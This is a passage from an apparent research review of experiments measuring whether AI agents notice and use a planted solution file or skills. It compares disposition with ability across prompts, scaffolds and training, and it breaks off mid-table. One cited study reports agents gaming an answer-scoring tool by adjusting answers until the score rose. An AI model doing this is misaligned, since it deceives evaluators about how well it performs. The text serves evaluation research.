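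A simple control, which Engländer and colleagues do not report, would find the real ceiling on the pass rate. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) uses runs that execute the author's solution without an agent and check whether the tests accept it. If the solutions pass 85% of the time on their own, the benchmark causes almost all of the remaining failures. If they pass 100%, the agent fails in about one run in six after interacting with a perfect solution, and the claim that it is able to use the solution needs some qualification.

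### What an order conveys besides attention

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the interventions change only what the agent attends to. An agent ordered to look for `solution.sh` and execute it also learns that the file exists, that it is relevant, that the agent may use it and that the user wants this done. Any of these could account for the rise in interactions from 37% to 95%. For example, the agent may have thought it improper to use the file until the order gave it permission, or it may not have understood what the file was for and executed it only because it was told to.

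*STOCKTAKE* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model holds a correct belief but doesn't act on it. Its agents must infer hidden events, such as a supplier starting to fail, from noisy symptoms. The benchmark compares each agent with a reference policy that receives the same observations. If the reference also knew the hidden events, it would do better partly because it had more information, and the comparison would overstate how much the agent loses by not acting on what it knows. The two Terminal-Bench conditions differ in information, because the agent under orders knows that the file matters and the baseline agent sees only its name.

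The two conditions that supply the solution's content differ more from the original situation, because there is no file to notice or open. They are still useful because an agent with the content in its prompt has to carry out the steps, whereas it could run a script without understanding it. With the content in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b passed 76.25% of runs, close to the baseline $q$ of 75%, which supports the claim that the model can use a solution once it has one.

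The other content condition is harder to reconcile with the argument. The same content helped only about half as much in the agent's first thought as in the user's prompt, but it should have helped equally if only attention mattered. The scaffold may have discarded that thought, but placement can also matter in itself. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that a gpt-oss model called its tools reliably when their definitions were in the system message, the part of the prompt with the highest authority, but not when the same definitions were in the developer message, which ranks just below it.

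Defenders of the argument have a good reply to most of this. Permission and authority affect whether an agent uses a file, but they don't give it the ability to use one. If an agent needs only permission to succeed, it already had the ability. These confounds therefore cast doubt on the diagnosis that the agent lacked attention, but not on its ability to use the solution.

The reply doesn't hold for recognising relevance. Engländer and colleagues define environmental curiosity partly as recognising that an observation matters, and an agent given an order doesn't have to recognise this itself. Only the request to reflect leaves this step to the agent, and it changed the outcome in a little over a third of the runs in which the agent would otherwise have ignored the file. In those runs, the agent evidently could recognise the file's relevance when asked to think about it. The experiment doesn't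 show whether, in the remaining runs, the agent failed to see the relevance or saw it and declined to act.

### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, used an intervention that combined fewer kinds of help. They changed something in an agent's environment that its usual strategy relied on, for example by making a directory read-only, and compared agents that had to discover the change with agents whose instructions stated it. The statement contained no orders or advice. Across seven models, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5, it recovered 59% to 82% of the performance lost to the change. Stating a fact can therefore help a great deal without an order. It still helps in more than one way, because an agent that knows about the change from the start can plan around it and doesn't have to work out why a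 command failed.

The equivalent for solution injection would be to tell the agent what `solution.sh` contains and leave the rest to it. Several other conditions would help to isolate what the order contributes:

| Condition | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| A message saying only "please continue" when the file first appears | The effect of an interruption at that moment |
| The request to reflect, with no solution in the environment | Whether reflection improves the agent's work in general |
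| "The directory contains `solution.sh`" | Pointing out the file without explaining it |
| "`solution.sh` contains a complete solution to this task" | Relevance, without an order |
| "You may use anything you find in the environment" | Permission, without naming the file |
| An order to run a script that plainly belongs to a different task | Obedience, without relevance |

If telling the agent what the file contains works as well as the order, the agent probably failed to recognise that the file was relevant. If general permission is enough, the obstacle was that the agent treated the file as off limits. If the agent runs the script from a different task 95% of the time when told to, the matching figure for `solution.sh` mainly shows that the agent follows instructions.

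An evaluator can also combine these messages to test whether one matters only when another is present. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) offers a design to follow. Its agents had to work out that a resource might have recovered. The researchers compared the basic instructions with two versions that added a short explanation but didn't reveal when the resource would recover. They crossed these three versions with two models, two report layouts and the presence or absence of one statistic, for a total of 24 conditions with 12 groups of agents in each.

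Such an experiment would be feasible on Terminal-Bench. Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two interaction rates near 50% takes roughly 400 independent runs per condition (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold), or five attempts at each of the 80 tasks.

AppWorld would suit this test even better because its help text already states that the command returns the complete solution. An order to call the command would therefore add less information than it does on Terminal-Bench. Engländer and colleagues ran their interventions only on Terminal-Bench, where agents ignore the solution least often.

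### Is the disposition absent?

On Terminal-Bench, "weak" would be a fairer description of the disposition than "absent", since gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 37% of runs and at least once on most tasks. But "weak" is also questionable, because the baseline prompt behind the 37% figure told the model to investigate every file, and the rate is lower without that instruction.

The results for gpt-oss-120b make the contrast between ability and disposition less clear. When told to investigate every file, it still passed over the solution in more than half of the runs in which it saw it. When the instruction named the solution file, it opened it nearly every time. If the model could recognise and investigate useful files and only lacked the habit, the general instruction should have been enough. It may have trouble keeping a general instruction in mind and applying it to a particular file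 several steps later, which would be a limit on its ability.

One reply is that people often neglect standing instructions they are able to follow. An employee who skims past a rule about checking every invoice can still check an invoice. The agent may also think that listing the files counts as investigating them. Both suggestions are reasonable, but there is no evidence for either here, and a limited ability would explain the behaviour as well as a weak habit would. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn of a related problem with propensity tests in general: when situations differ in difficulty, the rate of a behaviour reflects both what a system tends to do and what it can do. Noticing one useful command in a long help page may be harder than noticing one extra file in a small directory.

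Engländer and colleagues' attempts at training add a little to the doubt. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning: selecting examples in which the agent started by exploring, removing files partway through a task and putting them back, and inserting bad steps from which the agent had to recover. None raised the interaction rate. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a skill that a little retraining brings out was probably there already, so a quick success would have favoured the view that agents are able but not disposed. The failures are weaker evidence against it, because the training may have been badly suited to the purpose. The second and third kinds, for example, teach an agent to cope with disruption rather than to investigate something useful.

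Amayuelas and colleagues recommend a more cautious conclusion for systems whose internal workings can't be inspected: an evaluator should say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that the system lacks it. This is good advice about curiosity as a general trait, but it is unnecessarily cautious about a propensity under stated conditions, which a rate measures directly. An evaluator who observes three calls in 556 opportunities can say that this agent rarely calls the command in this set-up. That rate doesn't show whether the agent would be equally incurious elsewhere.

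### One model, one benchmark and 80 tasks

The pass rate rises across the five conditions by 4.1, 1.7, 14.6 and 5.4 points, but some of these increases may be due to chance. If the runs are independent and each intervention had 240 of them, each increase has a standard error of about 4 points, so only the third clearly exceeds chance. The difference between the baseline's 55.88% and the 61.67% with the solution in the agent's first thought could also be noise, though the gain over the 44.50% without any solution is too large to be chance. The total rise of 26 points from the baseline to the order is also far beyond sampling error.

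The baseline looks stable. In a separate experiment on whether to keep the agent's earlier reasoning in view, the pass rates with an injected solution were 56.25% and 55.42%, and the interaction rates were 35.83% and 40.41%, all close to the original figures.

Repeated attempts make results for the same 80 tasks more precise, but they don't add new tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that error bars calculated the standard way, using the central limit theorem, are misleading on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The standard errors above use that method, so they are only rough guides, especially to how the agent would do on other tasks. Since every condition used the same tasks, comparing them task by task would be more informative than comparing totals, but the paper on this experiment reports only totals.

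All the oracle interventions used gpt-oss-120b, and the study's set-up may not have shown this model at its best. On SWE-Bench Verified, the model passed 45.9% of runs without an injected solution, whereas OpenAI reports 62.4% at the same reasoning level in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A scaffold that improved its performance might also make it investigate files more or less often. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the evaluators elicited them. The same applies to a claim that a model has a capability but doesn't use it.

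On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b can use a complete solution, because it succeeded in more than four-fifths of the runs in which it opened the file after being told to. In the baseline condition, it left the same file unopened in most runs, despite a general instruction to investigate. Inability to carry out the solution therefore can't be the main reason it ignored the file. This justifies calling the agent "able but not disposed" to use the solution. The experiment doesn't show that the agent could recognise the file's relevance whenever it ignored it, so its ability to notice that the solution is worth using remains unproven. On SWE-Bench, it is uncertain whether gpt-oss-120b can even benefit from the file, and on AppWorld nobody has yet told the agent to call the command.

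## What changes the rate: prompts, reasoning, tools and training

gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 37.1% of its Terminal-Bench runs using one particular prompt, its highest reasoning setting and a scaffold whose only tool was a command shell. Engländer and colleagues varied each of these conditions and also compared models with different training. If the interaction rate is a property of the model, it should stay roughly the same under these changes, or at least the models should keep the same ranking.

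### Prompts and reasoning effort

The researchers tried five prompts on Terminal-Bench, with ten attempts at each of the 80 tasks. The base prompt explains how to use the terminal and tells the agent to complete the task, and the other four add instructions to it. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | interaction@1 | interaction@10 | pass@1 with solution | pass@1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
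| Base prompt | 23.1 | 56.3 | 48.5 | 40.0 |
| Explore the environment first | 29.3 | 71.3 | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| Explore, and be curious | 30.1 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 42.4 |
| Explore, and reflect after each command | 30.6 | 67.5 | 53.4 | 42.9 |
| Explore, and investigate every file | 37.1 | 82.5 | 55.9 | 44.5 |

If the runs are independent, the difference between two of these interaction rates has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the three middle prompts are indistinguishable. Telling the agent to explore raised the rate, as did telling it to investigate every file, an instruction included in the standard prompt for the main experiments on this benchmark. Telling it to be curious had almost no effect.

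The reflection prompt, as printed in the paper, also tells agents to investigate every file. If the agents received that text, adding the request to reflect lowered the interaction rate from 37.1% to 30.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt weakened the effect of the instruction to investigate. But the prompt's label refers only to exploration and reflection, so the printed version may contain a copying error.

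The pass rate without any solution rises in the same order as the interaction rate, and Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that curiosity also helps with ordinary tasks. The total rise is 4.5 points, a little under two standard errors. The instruction to explore also raised success on the unmodified versions of AppWorld (by 1.9 points) and SWE-Bench (by 4.4 points), but the paper gives no interaction rates for that comparison.

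Reasoning effort had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, raising it from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 11.1% to 37.1%. Part of the increase came from the agent discovering the solution more often, but the interaction rate among runs with a discovery also rose, from 17.7% at low effort to 36.7% at medium and 45.7% at high. On SWE-Bench, the same rate was about 2%, 6% and 18%, calculated by dividing the published averages. On AppWorld, the agent hardly ever called the command at any effort level, so an effect could not be measured.

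Low effort makes the agent generally worse, which complicates the comparison. At that setting, it passed only 6.7% of SWE-Bench runs and 4.2% of AppWorld runs, even with the solution available. An agent that can barely continue the task may fail to investigate a file for reasons that have little to do with curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues write that agents still ignore the solution in most runs "even with all investigated factors jointly optimized", and they infer that the limitation comes from training. But they tested the instruction to investigate every file only on Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, where the rate is lowest, nobody has tried an equivalent instruction, such as to look up every unfamiliar command before starting. The low rate there is therefore weak evidence of a limit that prompting can't overcome.

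### Tools and scaffolds

On SWE-Bench Verified, the researchers compared Terminus with SWE-agent, a scaffold with its own prompts and ways of running commands and shortening long outputs. In each scaffold, they tested gpt-oss-120b and the Command A model fine-tuned on software repair, first with only a shell and then with an added file-editing tool, `str_replace_editor`. The solution was present in every run. The table shows percentages, and its last two columns are interaction@1 divided by discovery@1.

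| Model and scaffold | pass@1, shell only | pass@1, with editor | Interactions per discovery, shell only | Interactions per discovery, with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 46.9 | 50.9 | 18 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 12.0 | 48.6 | 18 | 9 |
| Command A, Terminus | 42.7 | 44.6 | 23 | 20 |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 25.2 | 35.2 | 12 | 6 |

The editor raised task success and lowered interaction in all four pairings. Engländer and colleagues write that restricting agents to a shell "roughly doubles" interaction. That holds in SWE-agent, but in Terminus the rate without the editor is only about 1.6 times as high for gpt-oss-120b and 1.1 times for Command A. The largest change in the table is also hard to interpret, because gpt-oss-120b hardly worked in SWE-agent without the editor, passing 5.8% of runs when it was not given a solution to find.

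The researchers' explanation is that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing, whereas an agent with only a shell has to look around first. When agents did open the solution, they typically did so at step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it, so the editor seems to replace looking around, not just postpone it. Command A's fine-tuning on software repair did not include this editor, so the researchers suggest that the habit comes from pre-training. It could equally come from Cohere's earlier rounds of fine-tuning.

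Part of the effect might be a measurement error. The editor can display files as well as change them. If the search for the solution's name covered only shell commands, it missed any agent that opened the file only in the editor. The paper says that the search covered "any command executed by the agent", which may or may not include editor commands.

Even so, the result partly contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. The claim holds for the five prompts but not for the editor, which also raised success on the unmodified SWE-Bench. A developer who used pass rates to decide whether to include the editor would end up with the configuration in which agents investigate less.

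The table also shows that Command A investigates the solution more often than gpt-oss-120b in Terminus but less often in SWE-agent. This happens with and without the editor. One possible reason is that Command A was fine-tuned on data from Terminus runs, so SWE-agent was less familiar to it. An evaluator who used only one scaffold would have reported a ranking of the models that the other scaffold reverses.

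Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how common this is for success rates, using results from 22 benchmarks. They ask how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Simplified, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a + \varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds tested and $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the evaluator adds tasks. More tasks do nothing about the middle term. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models had only 0.15 to 0.84. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised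 the latter by at most 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues analysed task success, so their figures don't apply to interaction rates, but their argument does. Ten attempts at 500 tasks measure gpt-oss-120b's rate in Terminus very precisely, but they don't show what the rate would be in a third scaffold.

Some apparent effects of a scaffold are just noise, though. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a set of customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, while noise from a single trial was 0.133 in one set-up. Comparisons of scaffolds therefore need repeated runs as much as comparisons of models do.

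### Changes with little or no effect

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Engländer and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 on Terminal-Bench, and the interaction rate barely changed. This makes it unlikely that agents ignore the solution merely because they keep taking the most likely next step when opening the file is only slightly less likely.

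The result fits the argument of Amayuelas and colleagues that varied sampling shouldn't count as exploration driven by curiosity, because temperature changes only how an agent samples from a distribution that the model and its context have already fixed. Neither temperature nor a prompt changes the model's weights, but a prompt changes the context and therefore the distribution. On the evidence here, context matters much more than randomness.

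The file's name also made no difference. However, the SWE-Bench part of that test used SWE-agent with the editor, the setup in which gpt-oss-120b interacts least. It remains untested whether an explicit name would help an agent that has only a shell on SWE-Bench.

The form of the solution also has little effect on the rate as long as the agent can read it directly. Of the five levels of difficulty that Engländer and colleagues tried, only the two hardest lowered the rate. Those levels require the agent to decrypt a file or compare checksums, so a low rate could mean that the agent was not inclined to investigate or that it could not work out how. Evaluators who use these levels to track curiosity as models improve will therefore partly measure skill.

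### Narrow and broad training

To study training, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on three kinds of task: varied terminal tasks resembling Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld training tasks, and software repairs. For each task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and they kept the shortest successful one as a training example. They added an equal amount of general tool-use data. The results are percentages, measured with the solution present. Results for the software-repair model and all results on SWE-Bench come from a single training run, and the others are averages over three.

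| Tested on | Trained on | interaction@1 | interaction@10 | Interactions per discovery | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 50.3 | 92.9 | 63 | 45.1 | 83.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 40.8 | 81.7 | 63 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repair | 47.5 | 86.3 | 65 | 44.9 | 77.4 |
| AppWorld | Terminal tasks | 6.3 | 41.5 | 7 | 34.5 | 69.0 |
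| AppWorld | AppWorld | 3.7 | 26.9 | 4 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Bench | Terminal tasks | 14.8 | 65.0 | 16 | 42.2 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench | Software repair | 21.5 | 71.6 | 23 | 42.7 | 84.0 |

(For the AppWorld-trained model on AppWorld, the paper's text gives an interaction@10 of 29.8%, but the three training runs average 26.9%.)

The researchers regard AppWorld as a narrow subset of what Terminal-Bench covers, since four of the 80 Terminal-Bench tasks involve the same routine of finding and calling interfaces. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model passes more often with a single attempt, but with ten attempts the broadly trained model passes more tasks and also calls the "solution" command on more of them. The researchers conclude that narrow training reduces an agent's curiosity and the variety of approaches it tries.

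The evidence for less variety is weak. With 57 tasks, the difference in pass@10 is about one task, and it is no larger on the unmodified benchmark (64.3% against 62.0%). The evidence for the difference in interaction@10 is much stronger, because the gap is about eight tasks and every broadly trained model scored higher than every narrowly trained one.

On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained model interacted with the solution less often only because it came across it less often. Once they had seen the solution, all three models opened it at nearly the same rate, so narrow training did not make the model generally incurious. A more specific explanation for the AppWorld result is that the model had learned which help-page entries were worth attention, since it had presumably seen the same page throughout its training, never with a "solution" entry.

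A bigger limitation is that the study compares fine-tuned models only with each other, not with the same model before fine-tuning, so it can't show that training reduced anything. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does make a before-and-after comparison. It let agents explore three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without a task. After reinforcement learning on tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B reached 18.8% of checkpoints, down from 28.5%. This is good evidence that training can narrow exploration, but it is about whether agents find things, and the agents studied here mostly fail after they have found them.

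Training can narrow or widen what an agent can do, depending on the task. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered pass@8 on unfamiliar puzzles such as Sokoban and Sudoku but raised it greatly in ALFWorld and WebShop, which simulate household chores and online shopping.

### Do expert examples teach agents to ignore surprises?

Engländer and colleagues suggest that the lack of curiosity comes from the expert runs that models imitate. In those runs, the output of each command agrees with what the expert was planning, so the model learns to look for specific information and act on it, but gets no practice at using information it wasn't looking for. They suspect that reinforcement learning then strengthens this habit.

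The training data may have made the problem worse. Keeping only the shortest successful run for each task would tend to discard runs in which gpt-oss-120b stopped to examine something unexpected. Training on such short examples could then make a model incurious, whether or not anything in them contradicted the plan.

The results for the fine-tuned Command A models don't easily fit the hypothesis. The models imitated gpt-oss-120b, yet on Terminal-Bench all three opened the solution more often than gpt-oss-120b did. On AppWorld, the model trained on terminal tasks called the command in 6.3% of runs, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Command A may already have been more inclined to investigate than gpt-oss-120b before the fine-tuning, but there is no measurement from that stage to check this.

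The researchers tried three times to train for curiosity and failed. These failures leave open whether such training can work, because none of the attempts both placed something useful and unexpected where the agent would encounter it and showed an expert benefiting from it.

A proper test could compare two sets of training runs of equal length on the same tasks, all with a surprising item in the environment. In one set, the expert would examine the item and use it when it helped. In the other, the expert would carry on as planned. Some of the items should be useless, so that the model doesn't just learn to open everything. The final test should use a different kind of item from those in training, because the model might have learned only to open files called `solution.sh`. If the hypothesis is right, only the first set should raise the rate. The rate should also fall during ordinary fine-tuning,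 which researchers could check by testing the model at intervals.

It is harder to establish whether later training suppresses a curiosity that pre-training produced or never creates it, because a model fresh from pre-training can't operate as an agent. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning for agents mostly refines behaviour the starting model already shows. If so, it is more likely to teach agents to investigate on benchmarks where they already open the solution in a third of their runs than on those where they hardly ever do, because there are more examples to reward.

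### Asking for a behaviour or providing a tool for it

The editor makes a useful behaviour rarer, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes a useful behaviour more common. The agents in the study worked on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. Each environment contained specialist models published by other scientists, and the agent had to choose one and work out how to run it.

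The researchers varied how much they told the agent about the specialist, whether it reasoned and kept its reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked it to verify its answer, how much time it had, and the size of its language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task, for 8,640 runs in total. On the three tasks where the specialist beats the agent's own language model, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt, and about 61% among all completed runs. A difference between two configurations that were each run only once could therefore be largely due to chance.

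The prompts ranged from not mentioning verification to telling the agent not to submit an answer unless its own check was convincing. Across that range, the share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against some reference rose only from 19% to 22%. In about three-quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format.

In a further experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues gave two of the models a tool called `oracle_check`, which compares the agent's current answer with the correct one and returns a score. The share of runs that included a check against a reference roughly tripled, however the prompt was worded. On the three tasks mentioned above, Qwen3.5-122B closed 92% of the gap between its own unaided score and the specialist's, up from 82%, and Step-3.7-Flash closed 89%, up from 87%. The agents also predicted their own scores much more accurately, and the cost per run rose by 40% or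 more.

An agent could also abuse such a tool by adjusting its answer until the score went up. The researchers flagged this pattern in 4.4% of the 4,800 runs with the tool, and excluding those runs hardly changed the results.

They conclude that some behaviours are easier to build into the system than to request in a prompt, but caution that they have shown this for only one behaviour. The comparison also isn't quite even. Calling the tool counts as a check against a reference, so part of the increase follows from the definition. More importantly, an agent without the tool had to build its own check and may not have known how, so the tool supplied an ability as well as an opportunity to use it. A better comparison would give the agent a check it could have built itself, such as a script that scores its method on labelled examples it already has.

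Giving agents a tool that returns correct feedback wasn't enough on its own, either. Depending on the task, Step-3.7-Flash never called the tool in 35% to 49% of its runs, and Qwen3.5-122B never called it in 4% to 28%.

The astronomy quiz in the same study produced the opposite behaviour. The specialist answers 67% of the questions correctly, whereas the largest agent's language model would get about 97% right on its own. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. The system prompt had told them that pretrained models were available and "may or may not be relevant". Agents seem to readily use a resource when the prompt leads them to expect one, even when they would do better without it. Agents responded very differently to an unannounced `solution.sh`, though the solution-injection experiments used different models.

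### A weak disposition, or none apart from the conditions?

These results could mean that each model has a weak general tendency to investigate what it comes across, and that prompts, reasoning and tools increase or reduce it. They could also mean that there is no general tendency, only a separate rate of investigation for each configuration and environment.

A study by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests how to tell them apart. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how twelve features of a situation affect the rate at which models take unsanctioned actions, using 23 models and 11 environments. They describe the probability $P$ of such an action by

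$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_{M,E} + \sum_i c_i(F_i),$$

where $b_{M,E}$ is a baseline for model $M$ in environment $E$, and $c_i$ is the effect of feature $F_i$. They concentrate on the effects, because quite different tendencies can produce the same overall rate. They also measure each effect as a ratio of odds, so that a change from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as one from 33% to 50%.

Under the first reading, part of a model's baseline curiosity carries over from one environment to the next. A model that investigates more than another in one environment should then generally do so in others, and a given change in conditions should affect different models similarly. Under the second reading, the ranking of models by how much they investigate would change with the conditions.

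The effects in Engländer and colleagues' data are fairly consistent. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high multiplied its odds of interacting with a discovered solution by about 4 on Terminal-Bench and 10 on SWE-Bench. The editor reduced the odds of interaction by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 in all four pairings of model and scaffold.

The order of the models is much less consistent. It reverses between scaffolds, and for two versions of GLM it also reverses between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 interacted with the solution in about 63% of the runs where it discovered one, and its predecessor GLM-4.5 did so in 38%. On AppWorld, GLM-4.5 called the command in 2.5% of all runs and GLM-4.7 in 0.3%, so it is hard to say which of the two is more likely to investigate what it finds.

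Studies of other behaviour also find that both the prompt and the model matter. *EigenBench* (2025), which has language models judge how well other models' behaviour fits a set of values, tested five models with five assigned personas. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for 21%, so some differences between models persisted across personas. Järviniemi and colleagues found that giving a model a goal, or a conflict with human goals, pushed its behaviour in the expected direction in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. Adding irrelevant material to the environment had opposite effects on Anthropic's and Meta's models. Of the features they tested, this is the closest to hiding a useful file among useless ones.

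The second reading therefore seems more accurate about the level of curiosity, while the first has some support on how agents respond to changes. It is reasonable to generalise from these experiments that adding an editor makes agents investigate less on SWE-Bench. They do not show that GLM-4.7 is more curious than gpt-oss-120b in general, since that holds on Terminal-Bench but fails on SWE-Bench. These comparisons involve only a handful of models and two scaffolds. Running half a dozen models in several scaffolds, with equivalent prompts on all three benchmarks, would show how much of the variation depends on the model.

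## The same test with other kinds of information: instructions, changed environments and people

Few agents outside a test will find the complete answer to their task in a file. But they often have instructions they could read, surroundings that differ from what they expected, and users who know something they don't. For each of these, researchers have compared unaided agents with agents that get help from an evaluator.

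Such a comparison doesn't show by itself how much of the gap comes from disposition. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the order to run the solution also told the agent that the file was relevant. An intermediate condition gives a better estimate. The evaluator makes the agent take the step it tends to skip, such as opening a file or asking a question, but lets it decide which file or what question. Let $U$ be the success rate of the unaided agent, $M$ the rate when it has to take the step, and $O$ the rate when the evaluator supplies the right information directly. Then

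$$\text{share due to disposition} \approx \frac{M-U}{O-U}.$$

The rest of the gap comes from things the agent does badly even when it has to try, such as choosing the right file. Only some of the studies have an intermediate condition, so for the others the share due to each cause is a matter of judgement.

### Instruction files

Many scaffolds now let users install "skills", which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of work, sometimes with scripts. The scaffold always shows the agent each skill's name and a short description, but the agent decides whether to open the main file and read the rest.

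Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose designers wrote skills for each task. Some of these skills are close to injected solutions. For example, one task is to identify flood days at American water-monitoring stations, and its three skills give the interface to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for detecting floods. The researchers ran three models, each in a different scaffold, three times per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

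| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Task's own skills, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches 34,000 skills, including the task's own | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches 34,000 skills, without the task's own | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

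Claude gained 20 points from skills when it was ordered to open them and nearly 16 when it could choose, so it lost about a fifth of the benefit by not always opening them. Qwen lost almost half of its benefit (9.6 of 20.7 points), and Kimi lost none. With 252 runs per condition, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of a little over 4 points if the runs are independent. Claude's loss could therefore be due to chance, but Qwen's probably isn't.

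A simple explanation for Kimi's result is that the order to open skills had little left to change. Kimi already opened at least one in 86% of runs without being told to, compared with 62% for Claude. If skills raise Kimi's score by about 17 points, making it open them in the other 14% of runs would add roughly 2 points, which a test of this size can't detect. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that Kimi doesn't make good use of the skills it loads. That may be true, but Kimi gained nearly as much from skills as the other two models did.

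Adding irrelevant skills, for a total of five, lowered Claude's success rate to 43.5%. The share of runs in which it loaded all of the task's own skills fell from 49% to 31%. The success rate was 12 points lower than when Claude was ordered to load the skills. Not opening the right skills accounts for at most those 12 points, because irrelevant instructions can also mislead an agent that reads them. The researchers could have separated the two effects by ordering Claude to load the right skills while the irrelevant ones were present, but they didn't try it.

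When agents had to search for skills, much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant ones before they could open them. Claude's best search method put only about two-thirds of the relevant skills among its first five results.

### Making the model choose

Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, do have an intermediate condition. They took 5,400 problems from six existing benchmarks, covering tasks such as applying theorems, medical calculations and programming. They wrote 636 skills for these problems and mixed them with more than 25,000 from the web. For each problem, a keyword search selected 50 candidate skills, and the model saw their names and descriptions. In one condition, the model could choose whether to open a skill. In another, it had to pick one, and the full text was then added to its prompt. In a third, the researchers skipped the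 search and gave it the right skill.

The table gives success rates in per cent, then the percentage of problems on which the model opened a skill when free to choose, then the share due to disposition, which is calculated from the published averages with the formula above.

| Model | No skills | May open one | Must pick one | Given the right one | Opened a skill when free | Share due to disposition |
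|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 72.1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3 | 59.9 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 38 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43.4 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 28.3 | 60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 43.2 | 53.3 | 61.6 | 21.0 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 67.2 | 20.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.8 | 48.5 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 11.1 | 67 |

The four models that opened a skill on fewer than 30% of problems all lost more than half of the available benefit because of disposition. Llama-3.3-70B gained almost nothing from the skills when it could ignore them, but it could pick a useful one from 50 descriptions when it had to. Llama-3.1-8B, which already opened skills on most problems, gained almost nothing from being required to pick one. This is what one would expect if disposition were the obstacle for models that rarely open skills.

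The estimate has some weaknesses. Requiring the model to pick a skill hints that one of them is worth using. On the other hand, the right skill was sometimes missing from the 50 candidates, and the formula counts those failures against the model's ability. Most of the problems are also single questions rather than long tasks, where a useful description might appear among a lot of other text.

A model might leave skills unopened because it can manage without them. To check this, Su and colleagues compared how often each model opened a skill on problems it could solve without skills and on problems it couldn't. They included only problems for which a right skill was among the candidates. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, the rate was 36.9% in both groups. GPT-5.4 opened skills slightly more often on problems it couldn't solve alone (40.2%) than on those it could (34.4%).

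GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 were much better than Llama-3.1-8B at judging relevance. GPT-5.4 opened a skill on 36.6% of problems when the candidates included one that fit the problem, and on 3.6% when none did. GLM-5.1 opened one on 43.5% and 8.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B on 73.7% and 64.1%. So the stronger models can tell whether a skill fits the problem, but whether they open it depends little on whether they need it.

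### Opening too little and opening too much

An agent may open a skill and then not follow it. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured opening and following separately, with 177 tasks based on 79 real skills. They ran eight models in two scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and scored how much of the prescribed procedure each agent carried out. The table gives the results for six of the models in per cent.

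| Model | Claude Code: opened the skill | Claude Code: procedure followed once opened | Codex: opened the skill | Codex: procedure followed once opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
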